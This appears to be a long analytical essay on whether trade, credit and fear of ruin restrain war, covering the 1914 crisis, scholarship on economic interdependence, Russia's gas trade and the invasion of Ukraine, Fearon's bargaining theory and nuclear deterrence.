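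On 29 July a member of Parliament asked Lloyd George whether the Bank of England should call the bankers together. He replied that nothing in the financial situation made this "necessary or advisable" (Hansard, 1914). Vienna's stock exchange had closed two days earlier. By 30 July every exchange on the Continent had closed, and London and New York followed on the 31st. London's exchange, founded in 1773, had never closed like this before, and it did not reopen until January. City AM's *Lights out for darker skies* describes how the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 4 to 8 per cent in a day, while people queued outside to exchange their banknotes for gold.

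Nobody had planned for a crisis like this one, according to an Oxford University Press blog article, and the government improvised. It kept the banks shut until 7 August, let debtors postpone most payments, and issued paper notes for £1 and ten shillings. On 13 August the Treasury promised to cover any loss the Bank of England made by buying up the unpaid bills. NatWest Group's *August 1914* reports that there was no run when the banks reopened, and that customers at some branches were paying money in. On 4 August, the day Britain declared war, Lord Rothschild told his French cousins in a letter now in the Rothschild Archive that there would be plenty of time to discuss the various financial proposals, as the banks and the Stock Exchange were closed.

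Austria-Hungary declared war the day after Vienna's exchange closed, and Germany declared war on Russia the day after London's did. Angell and Jordan had been right that war would wreck the credit system. But they had assumed that credit would constrain governments, and within a week governments were able to suspend debts, close markets and create money. By the end of 1914 British government bonds had lost about 9 per cent and Austrian ones 23 per cent. These losses hurt investors but did not force any government to stop fighting.

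### Did trade fail in 1914?

Gartzke and Lupu argue that the First World War does not show interdependence to be useless, since it is only one case, chosen because war broke out. They compare all the main European crises from 1871 to 1914 instead. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and the upper Nile in 1898, and France and Germany nearly fought over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. In 1904 the Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats that it had mistaken for Japanese warships. These countries traded heavily with one another, and all the disputes ended peacefully. In the Balkans, where countries traded much less, disputes led to wars in 1876, 1877, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

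The war of 1914 also began in the Balkans. Austria-Hungary had stopped importing Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia found other customers, so the two had little trade left to lose. In Gartzke and Lupu's account, alliances spread the war to the richer powers. Germany and Russia had each abandoned an ally in an earlier crisis and wanted to look more reliable. They tied themselves so closely to Austria-Hungary and Serbia that these two, which had the least to lose, could decide for everyone. Trade even made matters worse in one respect, because Germany and Russia each expected the other to back down rather than fight such an expensive war.

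The comparison is useful but weak on Russia, which Gartzke and Lupu place in both groups, as an eastern power with little trade among its neighbours and as a close trading partner of the West. By their figures, Germany and Russia had the largest trading relationship in Europe, and the war between them turned a Balkan conflict into a general one. The crises that ended peacefully were also mostly about colonies, which a government could give up without endangering its survival, whereas Austrian leaders thought Serbia threatened their empire's existence. Gartzke and Lupu admit they cannot prove that trade restrained anyone, since they did not trace what ministers said in each crisis, but they do show that one war is poor evidence that trade has no effect.

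Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that trade can push a country toward peace or war, depending on what its leaders expect. A state that relies on foreign markets and expects them to stay open has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects others to shut it out, the same reliance gives it a reason to seize what it needs while it still can. His clearest example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. The United States cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked in December.

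Copeland applies this to Germany in 1914, which increasingly needed imported ore and food and feared that Russia, France and the British Empire would close their markets. The fear had some basis, because Germany's trade treaty with Russia was due to expire in 1917 and many Russians wanted better terms. But Britain still let German goods in freely, and German exports had never been higher. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book called its central argument sensible but had doubts about the theory and the choice of evidence. Gartzke objected that stressing the future was not new, because a government can only lose future trade. His objection is logically fair, but Copeland's point is still useful in practice, because someone who looked only at the trade figures for 1940 would have judged Japan well restrained by trade.

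David Rowe's *The Tragedy of Liberalism* (2005) argues that globalisation helped to cause the war by restraining governments. Growing trade raised wages in Europe, which made soldiers more expensive to recruit, and it strengthened voters and businesses who disliked paying for armies. Governments that wanted to keep the peace therefore found it harder to build forces strong enough to deter an attack. The argument fits Britain best, because Britain relied on volunteers and in August 1914 could send only about 100,000 men to France, too few to worry German planners. It fits the Continent less well, because France and Germany conscripted their soldiers and both enlarged their armies in 1913. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of William Mulligan's book *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, also treats trade and financial links as a source of tension before 1914,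 though its argument is broader than Rowe's.

Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) shows how one state might use interdependence against another. Britain owned nearly half the world's merchant ships, insured many of the others, controlled most undersea telegraph cables and financed much of the world's trade. By Lambert's account, the Admiralty planned to deny Germany all these services at once and cause the kind of financial collapse Angell had described. The government approved the idea in 1912 and tried it in August 1914, but gave up within weeks because the measures were hurting British firms and infuriating the United States, whose exporters depended on the same banks and ships. Britain then fell back on a slower blockade. Other historians, including John Coogan, think Lambert has turned scattered proposals into a war plan the government never really adopted. Even if Lambert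 is right, the plan could not have deterred Germany, because Britain kept it secret.

Trade and finance tend to run through a few central points, such as London's banks in 1914. A government that controls one of them can watch its rivals or cut them off, a power that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named "weaponised interdependence" in 2019. Interdependence may therefore frighten the weaker partner into keeping the peace, but it also gives that partner a reason to end its dependence.

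### Counting disputes

A single war cannot show whether trade usually helps prevent war, so political scientists have used statistics. They compare pairs of countries year by year to see whether those that trade more with each other have fewer militarised disputes, meaning threats, shows of force or fighting. They also account for other influences such as shared borders, alliances, military strength and democracy.

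John Oneal and Bruce Russett did this for 1950 to 1985 in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), and later extended the work back to the 1880s. For each pair of countries, they measured trade as a share of each country's national income and used the figure for the less dependent one, reasoning that it would feel freer to fight. In their later work, a pair well above the average in trade was roughly 40 per cent less likely to have a dispute in a given year. This is a large effect, but it leaves plenty of risk. If two rivals had a 5 per cent chance of a dispute each year, a 40 per cent cut would lower it to 3 per cent, and their chance of at least one dispute over ten years would fall from about 40 per cent to 26 per cent.

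Katherine Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She studied 14,341 yearly observations of pairs of countries between 1870 and 1938, which included 270 disputes and 14 wars. Extensive economic ties made disputes more likely but had no effect on whether wars occurred. Trade was most likely to promote peace where two countries depended on each other about equally. Her result on wars is weak evidence either way, because 14 wars are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

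Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured dependence. Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade. In 1913 Austria-Hungary did 37 per cent of its trade with Germany, while France did 12 per cent, so by this measure Austria-Hungary was about three times as dependent on Germany. But Austria-Hungary's foreign trade came to only about 16 per cent of its national income, against about 54 per cent for France, according to estimates that Gartzke and Lupu collected. Trade with Germany was therefore worth about 6 per cent of national income in both countries. Barbieri's measure can make a fairly closed economy look very dependent on a partner even when it has little to lose.

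It is also unclear whether trade produces peace or peace produces trade, since firms avoid countries where they expect trouble. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny found in 2004 that conflict affected trade more clearly than trade affected conflict. In 2007 Michael Ward, Randolph Siverson and Xun Cao found no relationship between trade and conflict once they accounted for geography and for the way one dispute draws in other countries.

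*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, offers a way to reconcile some of these results, using data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000. Two countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to fight, because both would lose the trade. But a country that trades with many others can replace a lost partner more easily, so it loses less by going to war with any one of them. The paper found both effects, and they were surprisingly large for countries close together. World trade can therefore grow while two neighbours become more likely to fight. A 2026 article by Michael-David Mangini and Stephen Chaudoin is consistent with this, finding that by some measures countries depend no more on trade with one another than they did in the late twentieth century.

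All this work assumes that war stops trade between enemies. Mariya Grinberg's *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021) shows that it often does not. Governments keep trading goods that an enemy would need a long time to turn into military strength, especially if they expect the war to end before then. Leaders who know they can keep some of their trade have less to fear from war.

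### Russian gas and the invasion of Ukraine

For decades, German governments led by both main parties bought Russian gas partly because they believed trade would make Russia a safer neighbour. By 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports and over a quarter of its oil imports. Europe bought most of Russia's gas exports and about half of its crude oil exports. Despite this trade, Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

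Both sides lost heavily. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total, and shut several Russian banks out of SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Russia's pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by about four-fifths in two years, and in 2023 the state gas company Gazprom made its first annual loss in over two decades. European gas prices in August 2022 were over ten times their level in early 2021. EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and firms from energy prices, according to the think tank Bruegel. But Russia earned a record trade surplus in 2022, because the price of its exports rose faster than the quantity fell, and its economy was growing again the next year.

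None of the three original mechanisms stopped the invasion. The Russian government had little debt and over $600 billion in reserves, so it did not need lenders. Business leaders had no real say, and President Vladimir Putin met them in the Kremlin on the evening after the attack had begun. He probably expected some losses, but Western sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 had been mild, and he seems to have expected a short war. He also had reason to think Europe's need for gas would discourage it from helping Ukraine. Both sides had treated the gas trade as a restraint on the other.

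Gartzke and Lupu's account fits Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fairly well. During the 2014 crisis, *What World War I Can Tell Us About International Commerce and War* (Gartzke and Lupu 2014) suggested that 1914 could offer lessons if commerce and war were still linked in a similar way. Russia bought more than a quarter of Ukraine's exports in 2011 but only about 5 per cent in 2021, so the war broke out between two countries that had already stopped trading much with each other. Russia and the EU, which still traded heavily, did not fight, though NATO's nuclear weapons explain this at least as well as the gas trade does.

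Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's argument about other partners also fits. India had bought almost no Russian oil before the war but soon became one of Russia's biggest customers, alongside China. Copeland's theory fits less well. Europe's plan to burn less gas in the long run might have made Russia pessimistic, but Russia had just finished a second pipeline under the Baltic to sell Germany more. Rowe could point out that Europe spent little on its armies during the years of cheap gas, although higher wages were hardly the main reason.

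Both sides also tried to use the trade as a weapon. In 2022 Gazprom cut deliveries to one European country after another, and Western governments used their control of the financial system to impose sanctions that included a freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves. They had threatened severe sanctions before the invasion but had not mentioned the freeze. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said a month after the invasion that nobody had predicted it. Like the British plan that Lambert describes, the freeze could not work as a deterrent because its target did not know about it in advance.

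Russia and Ukraine continued some trade during their war, as Grinberg's work would suggest. Russia kept paying Ukraine to pipe Russian gas to Europe until the contract expired on 1 January 2025. In December 2025 the EU agreed to end its remaining imports of Russian gas by late 2027. This will reduce Russia's power over Europe's energy supply, but it will also leave Russia with less European trade to lose if it considers another war.

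## Why governments went to war in 1914 despite the warnings

Trade and credit did not prevent the war, but fear of the damage it would do might have held governments back. Historians long thought that the leaders of 1914 had not foreseen that damage. More recent work suggests that many of them did foresee it, at least in outline, but feared something else more.

### A short war or a long one

In the older view, Europe's leaders expected to win within months. CSBA's *The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I* repeats this view, arguing that governments risked war because they thought they could get what they wanted with little sacrifice. Farrar's *The short-war illusion* (1972) applies the phrase in its title to German strategy from August to December 1914.

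The German war plan seems to support this. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until the end of 1905, left his successor a plan to march through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation, and then turn on Russia. Stein (2021) notes in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that the staff never worked out the Russian half of the plan.

A government may plan for a short war because it does not think it could win a long one. According to *The American Interest*, Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia, so the General Staff sought an early, decisive battle. Förster (1995), in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*, treats the staff's faith in a short war as a myth.

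German chiefs of staff had themselves warned of a long war. Helmuth von Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870, told the German parliament in 1890 that the next war might last seven years, or thirty. Bloch cited him for the view that it could not be decided in less than two. Moltke's nephew, also named Helmuth, who succeeded Schlieffen as chief of staff, had warned the Kaiser in 1905 that a war with France would be a long struggle that would exhaust the German people even if they won. According to Stein, the military writers Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume also expected a long war, and both sides of the argument over its length agreed that the fighting would be very destructive. They concluded that Germany had to attack as hard and as fast as it could, while Bloch had concluded from much the same forecast that the great powers could not rationally go to war.

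The younger Moltke took some precautions against a long war. He dropped the planned invasion of the Netherlands so that a blockaded Germany could still get goods through a neutral neighbour, and he asked for long-term stockpiles. The Prussian War Ministry blocked the stockpiles because it assumed that modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up. Bloch and Angell had both stressed this fragility, hoping to frighten governments out of war, but the ministry took it as a reason to expect a short war.

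According to Bloch, the French army's objections had ended Burdeau's inquiry into how the French would get their daily bread during a war. Bloch compared this to preparing for a naval war without checking that there was a sea. He gave no date for the episode and is the only source for it, but it fits with what happened in Berlin. In both countries, officials who might have measured the cost of a long war met resistance from others who did not want to fund the work or hear the results.

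Several civilians nevertheless saw the danger. In February 1914 Pyotr Durnovo, a former Russian interior minister, warned Nicholas II that war with Germany would probably end in social revolution. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, said in June that a world war would strengthen the socialists and bring down many thrones. On 23 July Sir Edward Grey made a prediction much like Bloch's, telling the Austrian ambassador that a war among four great powers would, whoever won, cause the collapse of European credit and industry and a state of things "worse than that of 1848", the year of revolutions. At the end of July, Moltke wrote to Bethmann that the coming war would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades.

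Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, concludes that recent historians have overturned the idea of a short-war illusion. That conclusion is persuasive about Moltke and his circle, but it goes too far if it means that nobody hoped for a quick victory. Every continental army had planned for one. In Vienna the hope lasted into the first weeks of the war. *The First World War* describes the war minister announcing on 7 September that he had 915,000 fur jerkins in stock in case the fighting went on into winter. Leaders knew that a long and ruinous war was possible, but not how likely it was. According to the restraint claim, that possibility alone should have made them very careful.

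### The crises of 1905 to 1913

For several years governments were careful. In 1905 Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco while Russia, France's ally, was losing to Japan and facing a revolution at home. Germany would never have a better chance to fight France alone, and Schlieffen called for a preventive war, one started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The government refused, and Stein thinks Schlieffen probably lost his job because of the demand. Bismarck had turned down similar requests from the elder Moltke in 1875 and 1887. The dispute over Morocco went to an international conference at Algeciras in 1906, where Germany got very little and accepted the result.

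In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which it had occupied for thirty years and which Serbia wanted. Russia supported Serbia until March 1909, when Germany demanded that it accept the annexation. The Russian army had not recovered from the war with Japan, and Russia gave way. A second dispute over Morocco, in 1911, also ended without war, in a bargain.

The most dangerous crisis came in the winter of 1912–13. Serbia and its allies had driven the Ottoman Empire out of most of its remaining European territory, and Serbia wanted a port on the Adriatic, which Austria-Hungary would not allow. Austria-Hungary and Russia kept extra troops near their common border for months. In November 1912 Nicholas II was ready to mobilise part of his army, but his prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, talked him out of it. Ambassadors meeting in London agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia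 away from the sea, and both empires sent their extra troops home in the spring.

Fear of a general war helped to end all these disputes, though it was not the only reason. Russia was too weak to fight in 1909, and few people in Berlin thought Morocco was worth a war. Still, governments with large armies repeatedly accepted less than they had asked for, despite angry press coverage, as Bloch and Angell would have hoped.

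The settlements also made the next crisis more dangerous. Russian ministers remembered 1909 as a humiliation and did not want another. Austrian ministers learned that threats worked, especially in October 1913, when they gave Serbia eight days to withdraw its troops from Albania and Serbia obeyed. Morgan-Owen reports the historian Holger Afflerbach's view that repeated war scares may have led people to believe that negotiation would always avert a war. According to HistoryNet, Europeans half expected a war some day but were surprised when it came, because they had come through so many similar crises in the previous five years.

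### Five capitals in July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, most of Austria-Hungary's ministers wanted a war with Serbia. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory since 1912, and they feared that it would attract the millions of South Slavs living under Habsburg rule. Morgan-Owen describes alarmed reports from General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, about a possible Serb uprising there. Ministers also worried that Germany would no longer value Austria-Hungary as an ally if it let the murder go unpunished. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, resisted for a week because he feared that Russia would join in. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of staff, had been demanding war with Serbia for years. He thought the odds had been good in 1909 and fair in 1913, and that war was now a gamble, but he still wanted to fight. Austria-Hungary delivered an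 ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July and declared war on the 28th, although Serbia had accepted most of the demands.

In Berlin, the Kaiser and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg promised on 5 and 6 July to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did. They hoped for a quick local war that Russia would stay out of. If Russia did intervene, they preferred to fight it in 1914 rather than a few years later, when its army would be larger. They also feared losing their only reliable ally.

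At a meeting in St Petersburg on 24 July, Russian ministers argued that their earlier concessions had only encouraged Germany to ask for more. If Russia abandoned Serbia, they thought, it would lose its influence in the Balkans and the public would not forgive the government. Revolution was already a real danger. Morgan-Owen counts 1.3 million Russian workers who had gone on strike since January. The ministers feared that either a war or another retreat might endanger the regime. Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day.

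France had about 39 million people and Germany more than 65 million, so French leaders feared above all that Russia would desert them. President Raymond Poincaré visited St Petersburg just before Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and assured his hosts of French support. France then kept its troops ten kilometres back from the German border so that Britain could see who attacked first. Neutrality would not have been safe either, because the German ambassador had secret instructions to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a guarantee if France offered to stay out. Germany declared war on France on 3 August.

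Most of the British cabinet opposed intervention as late as 1 August. Grey feared that if Britain stood aside, it would face either a Germany that dominated the Continent or a victorious France and Russia that owed it nothing. He was ready to resign, and other ministers feared that the government would fall and the Conservatives would take the country to war anyway. The German invasion of Belgium on 4 August persuaded most of them to support war, though two ministers resigned.

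In every capital, ministers did not know how destructive a war would be, but they thought they could foresee what they would lose by avoiding one. Some drew back when the danger began to look real. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and wrote that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and negotiate. Bethmann passed on the proposal that night, after Austria-Hungary had declared war, but left out the Kaiser's view that war was no longer justified. Early on 30 July, once Grey had warned that Britain would probably not stay neutral, Bethmann pressed Vienna to negotiate. But the same day Moltke urged Conrad to mobilise against Russia at once.

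The events of July and August 1914 do not fit Mahan's warning that the danger came from the temper of peoples. Crowds did cheer in several capitals, but about 750,000 Germans joined socialist protests against the war in the last days of July, and the rush of volunteers in Germany and Britain came after the declarations of war. Ministers cared about public opinion mainly because they needed support for a war they were already considering. The claim that the war would be over by Christmas spread later, when it was used to reproach British men who had not yet enlisted.

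### The pressure to attack first

In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that soldiers' faith in attack helped to cause the war. If attacking is easy, a state gains by striking first, fears a growing neighbour more, and has less time to negotiate once anyone mobilises. Bloch wanted governments to know that attackers would fail so that they would not attack. Van Evera's argument suggests a second benefit, which Bloch made little of. Governments that knew attacks would fail would also have had less reason to fear one another, because a neighbour with a larger army would still have had to cross the fire zone.

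Armies preferred to attack for several reasons. Jack Snyder (1984) argued that offensive plans suited officers because they justified larger budgets and let the army set the pace of a war instead of waiting for orders. *Men against Fire* (Howard, 1984) stresses morale. Officers expected very heavy losses, and many saw a nation's willingness to bear them as a sign of its strength. Koenigsberg, in *Review Essay of Military Strategy and the Origins of the First World*, quotes President Armand Fallières saying that "the offensive alone is suited to the temperament of French soldiers". Balck, the German tactician, worried that rising living standards were making men less willing to sacrifice themselves. Koenigsberg describes the whole war as a competition in sacrifice. This may help explain how some generals fought, but the ministers who debated in July were not trying to display their countries'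 courage.

Under the German plan, mobilisation meant war. Moltke would not cross the Netherlands, so his armies had to pass through a narrow part of Belgium, which they could do only if they seized the fortress of Liège within days of mobilising. Russia and France, by contrast, could call up their armies and wait. In 1913 Moltke had also stopped updating the plan for a campaign mainly against Russia, which left Germany unable to fight Russia without attacking France first. When a mistaken report from London on 1 August suggested that Britain might keep France neutral, the Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east, but Moltke replied that it could not be done.

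These plans explain the speed of the last few days better than the crisis itself. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that European governments had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, so the advantage of striking first cannot have made war irresistible. He adds that the advantage did not worry leaders until late in the crisis, and that they saw political reasons not to go first. Bethmann waited for Russia to mobilise so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves, even though each day gave the Russian army a head start. Railway timetables had little influence on the choices in Vienna and Berlin in early July that created the crisis. Stein also finds that German chancellors had approved the army's plans, so the generals did not trap an unwilling government.

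### German risk-taking or shared miscalculation

The Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on Germany in a 1961 book, published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. He relied heavily on a list of war aims that Bethmann approved in September 1914, which included annexing French iron ore fields, turning Belgium into a dependent state and creating an economic union under German leadership. In a second book, Fischer argued that German leaders had been preparing for war since the Kaiser met his military chiefs in December 1912.

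The September list shows what Germany wanted once it was winning, but not why it had gone to war that summer. The case that Germany had planned the war since 1912 is even weaker. Germany did enlarge its army in 1913, but a government that had settled on war is unlikely to have let the War Ministry refuse to stockpile food and ammunition. Many of Fischer's successors argue more modestly that Germany's leaders took a deliberate risk, hoping to split their opponents without a war but willing to fight a general war if that failed. The July documents support this reading well.

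In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility more widely than Fischer did. He describes leaders in every capital misreading one another, and gives more attention to Serbian officers' links with the assassins, French encouragement of Russia, and Russia's early military preparations. His account explains why the crisis was so hard to control, since each government knew its own fears and discounted everyone else's. But although leaders on all sides misjudged one another, Austria-Hungary and Germany took more of the initiative. Austria-Hungary chose a war with Serbia, Germany backed it knowing that Russia might fight, and only then did Russia have to decide whether to mobilise. Clark's title also suggests that leaders could not see the horror ahead, which is hard to reconcile with what Grey, Bethmann and Moltke said at the time.

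Fear of ruin failed to restrain governments in 1914, whichever account of the blame is right. Fischer's successors argue that Germany's leaders knew a general war might ruin them and still took the chance, while in Clark's account governments that all wanted to avoid such a war stumbled into it together.

### Why costly wars happen at all

Fearon asked why two governments that both know war will harm them do not avoid it by agreeing to the settlement that fighting would produce. Leaders may be irrational, or they may leave soldiers and taxpayers to bear the losses. Fearon accepted that both explanations matter, but he wanted to know whether rational leaders who considered all the losses could still end up fighting.

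He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Both sides would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. If war cost each side $40 instead, it would be worth only $10, and any split that gave each more than $10 would be better than fighting.

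Bloch was right that ruinous weapons create more possible settlements that would leave both sides in a dispute better off than war. But governments may still fail to agree on one.

States may fail to reach a deal because each side hides what it knows. If both states in the example are sure they will win, each expects to gain $80 from a war that costs it $20, and no split of the $100 can satisfy them both. A deal would become possible only if war cost each side at least $50. In principle they could share what they know and correct their estimates, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, so neither can believe what the other says.

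Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without ruining it.

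In July 1914, some German leaders doubted warnings that other powers would fight. On 18 July, the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. When reports arrived that Britain might join in, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, suspected that Britain and France were only trying to keep Russia's friendship and did not expect to fight.

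Bethmann also hid his own position because he did not want German socialists or the British public to see Germany as the aggressor. He avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to support Grey's proposal for a conference. As a result, Grey may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to give Germany a stronger warning.

The fear of war made war more likely. If everyone knows that a war would be disastrous, a threat to start one sounds like a bluff. A government that really means to fight has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and this brings war closer. A state that believes its rival dreads war will also demand more, because it expects the rival to give up more. Austria-Hungary and Germany both expected Russia to back down as it had in 1909.

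### When waiting is worse than fighting

Even governments that know everything about each other can fail to reach an agreement if neither trusts the other to keep it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. For example, two rivals may both prefer a bargain to war, but if the balance of power is about to shift, nothing will stop the side that gains power from demanding new terms later.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. One has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now but will have only a 30 per cent chance in a few years, and a war at either time would do it damage equal to 20. If it fights now, it can expect 70 minus 20, or 50. If it waits, a war will be worth only 30 minus 20, or 10, to it, so its rival will be able to offer it 10 and keep the rest. The weakening state fights now because it can count on only 10 if it waits.

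If war also does the rival 20 worth of damage, fighting now is worth only 10 to it, because it has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Both sides would therefore prefer any agreement that gave the weakening state between 50 and 90 to war. The rival would be willing to promise 60 today to avoid being attacked. But in a few years it could break the promise, and the weakening state would have to accept 10 or fight a war it would probably lose.

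Making war more expensive does surprisingly little to change this choice.

| Cost of war to the weakening state | Expected result of fighting now | What waiting guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | −10 | 0 |

As long as war costs no more than 30, fighting now is worth 40 more than waiting, because a higher cost reduces the value of fighting now and of threatening to fight later by the same amount. At a cost of 60, fighting now yields only 10, but the state still fights because waiting guarantees it nothing. It would expect to lose 30 by fighting later, so it could not credibly threaten to do so, and its rival could take everything. War becomes worse than conceding the whole prize only when the cost rises above 70.

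The example assumes that both sides agree on the odds, care only about the average result, and know that the winner takes everything. It also assumes that the prize yields nothing until after the balance has shifted, and that the rival will then offer as little as it can. If the rival could give the weakening state slightly more than 40 in advance, with no way to take it back, that state would have no reason to fight. In Fearon's fuller version, the states divide the prize again in every period, and the rising state can give up its whole share at the start. War still breaks out if the expected shift is large enough compared with the losses from fighting. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks and in disputes over strategic territory, where a concession today makes the next demand harder to resist. He argues that the danger in each case comes from large, rapid shifts in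 power.

Angell had a good case that provinces and indemnities were worth less than governments imagined. If the prize in the example were worth only 25, a 70 per cent chance of winning it would be worth 17.5, and a war costing 20 would make no sense. But the governments of 1914 thought they were fighting for their security and their alliances, and Angell had never claimed that these were worthless.

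### Germany and the growth of Russia

Russia was becoming a stronger military power. In 1913 and 1914 its government adopted a programme to enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and France lent it money for railways that would carry troops to the German border more quickly. In a letter of July 1914, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that within a few years Russia would be ready to fight and would crush Germany by weight of numbers. He said he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came.

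Fearon argues that Germany did not need to expect a Russian attack to think this way. A stronger Russia could have pursued its aims in the Balkans more boldly without fighting anyone, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept this. German and Austrian leaders thought this might break up the Habsburg empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone until 1917, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

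A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own strength. Russia could have stopped building the railways, and Germany could have seen that it had. But France had lent Russia the money for them so that Russia would attack Germany sooner if war came, and stopping would have risked the alliance. It would also have left Russia weaker against two neighbours that had threatened it in 1909.

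Germany's leaders may also have been wrong to think that their chances in a war were getting worse. Max Warburg disputed this when he told the Kaiser that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. The case for fighting in 1914 depended on that decline, because Germany would have lost nothing by waiting if its chances had been as good in 1917. German industry was far larger than Russia's, and Russia, with its strikes in 1914, hardly looked about to dominate Europe. But Warburg was thinking about wealth, while Moltke counted divisions and the days they needed to reach the frontier, and the Kaiser consulted Moltke about wars.

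Germany's refusal to start a preventive war in 1905 is hard to explain with the theory. Its advantage was greater then than it would ever be again, and Russia's recovery was easy to foresee. Perhaps nobody knew how fast Russia would recover, and Germany did not yet have an ally in danger. These reasons are compatible with the theory, but no one could have predicted the refusal from it. A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, governments also passed up many chances to start one.

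Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth was only one cause of the war. Early in July, German leaders still hoped that Russia would let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia. In his account, the fear made them willing to run a serious risk of war, and bluffing and concealment on all sides then made war more likely. This fits the evidence better than the view that Germany simply decided to attack before 1917, because it also explains why Bethmann tried to restrain Vienna when Britain's warning arrived.

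Bloch's forecast could stop such a government only if it convinced ministers that war would be worse than everything they might lose by staying at peace. Bethmann, who expected a world war to topple thrones, came close to believing this, but he thought the ruin of war was only possible and Germany's decline nearly certain. As evidence of his state of mind, historians usually cite the diary of his assistant Kurt Riezler, who recorded him in mid-July calling the coming action a leap in the dark and a duty.

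## Fear of ruin as a restraint: nuclear weapons and AI

Bloch told Stead that a weapon terrible enough to end war would do so only after mankind had experienced it. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each, and the great powers have not fought a general war since. This is evidence against treating 1914 as proof that fear of ruin cannot restrain governments. Bloch may have been right that such fear would keep the peace, and wrong only in expecting it from the weapons of his own time, about fifty years too early.

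### What nuclear ruin has that Bloch's lacked

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, gave three reasons why the superpowers had treated each other so cautiously. An all-out nuclear war would cause unimaginable destruction, neither side could escape it, and it could happen within days or even hours.

Neither side could escape the destruction of a nuclear war, and this matters more than the number of deaths. Britain and France were no better off after the Second World War than before it, but they were better off than if Hitler had won, so it made sense for them to fight. Jervis argued that this could not be true of any country after an all-out nuclear war, because the concessions needed to avoid the war would have done less harm.

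A state that is losing a conventional war can ask for terms before its losses become unbearable. Governments still had that hope in 1914, and the Russian and German monarchies both had years to stop fighting. The speed of nuclear weapons removes that hope, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Jervis accepted that leaders might try to fight a limited nuclear war and bargain as they went, but they could never be sure of having the time.

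Ministers in 1914 knew that a long and ruinous war was possible, but they could still hope for a quick victory. Nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, "left no room for doubt about their effects", which made it less tempting to gamble on a cunning plan. Leaders would also be in more danger themselves. Franz Joseph kept his throne until he died, but a nuclear war would reach the people who ordered it, because Washington and Moscow would be among the first targets.

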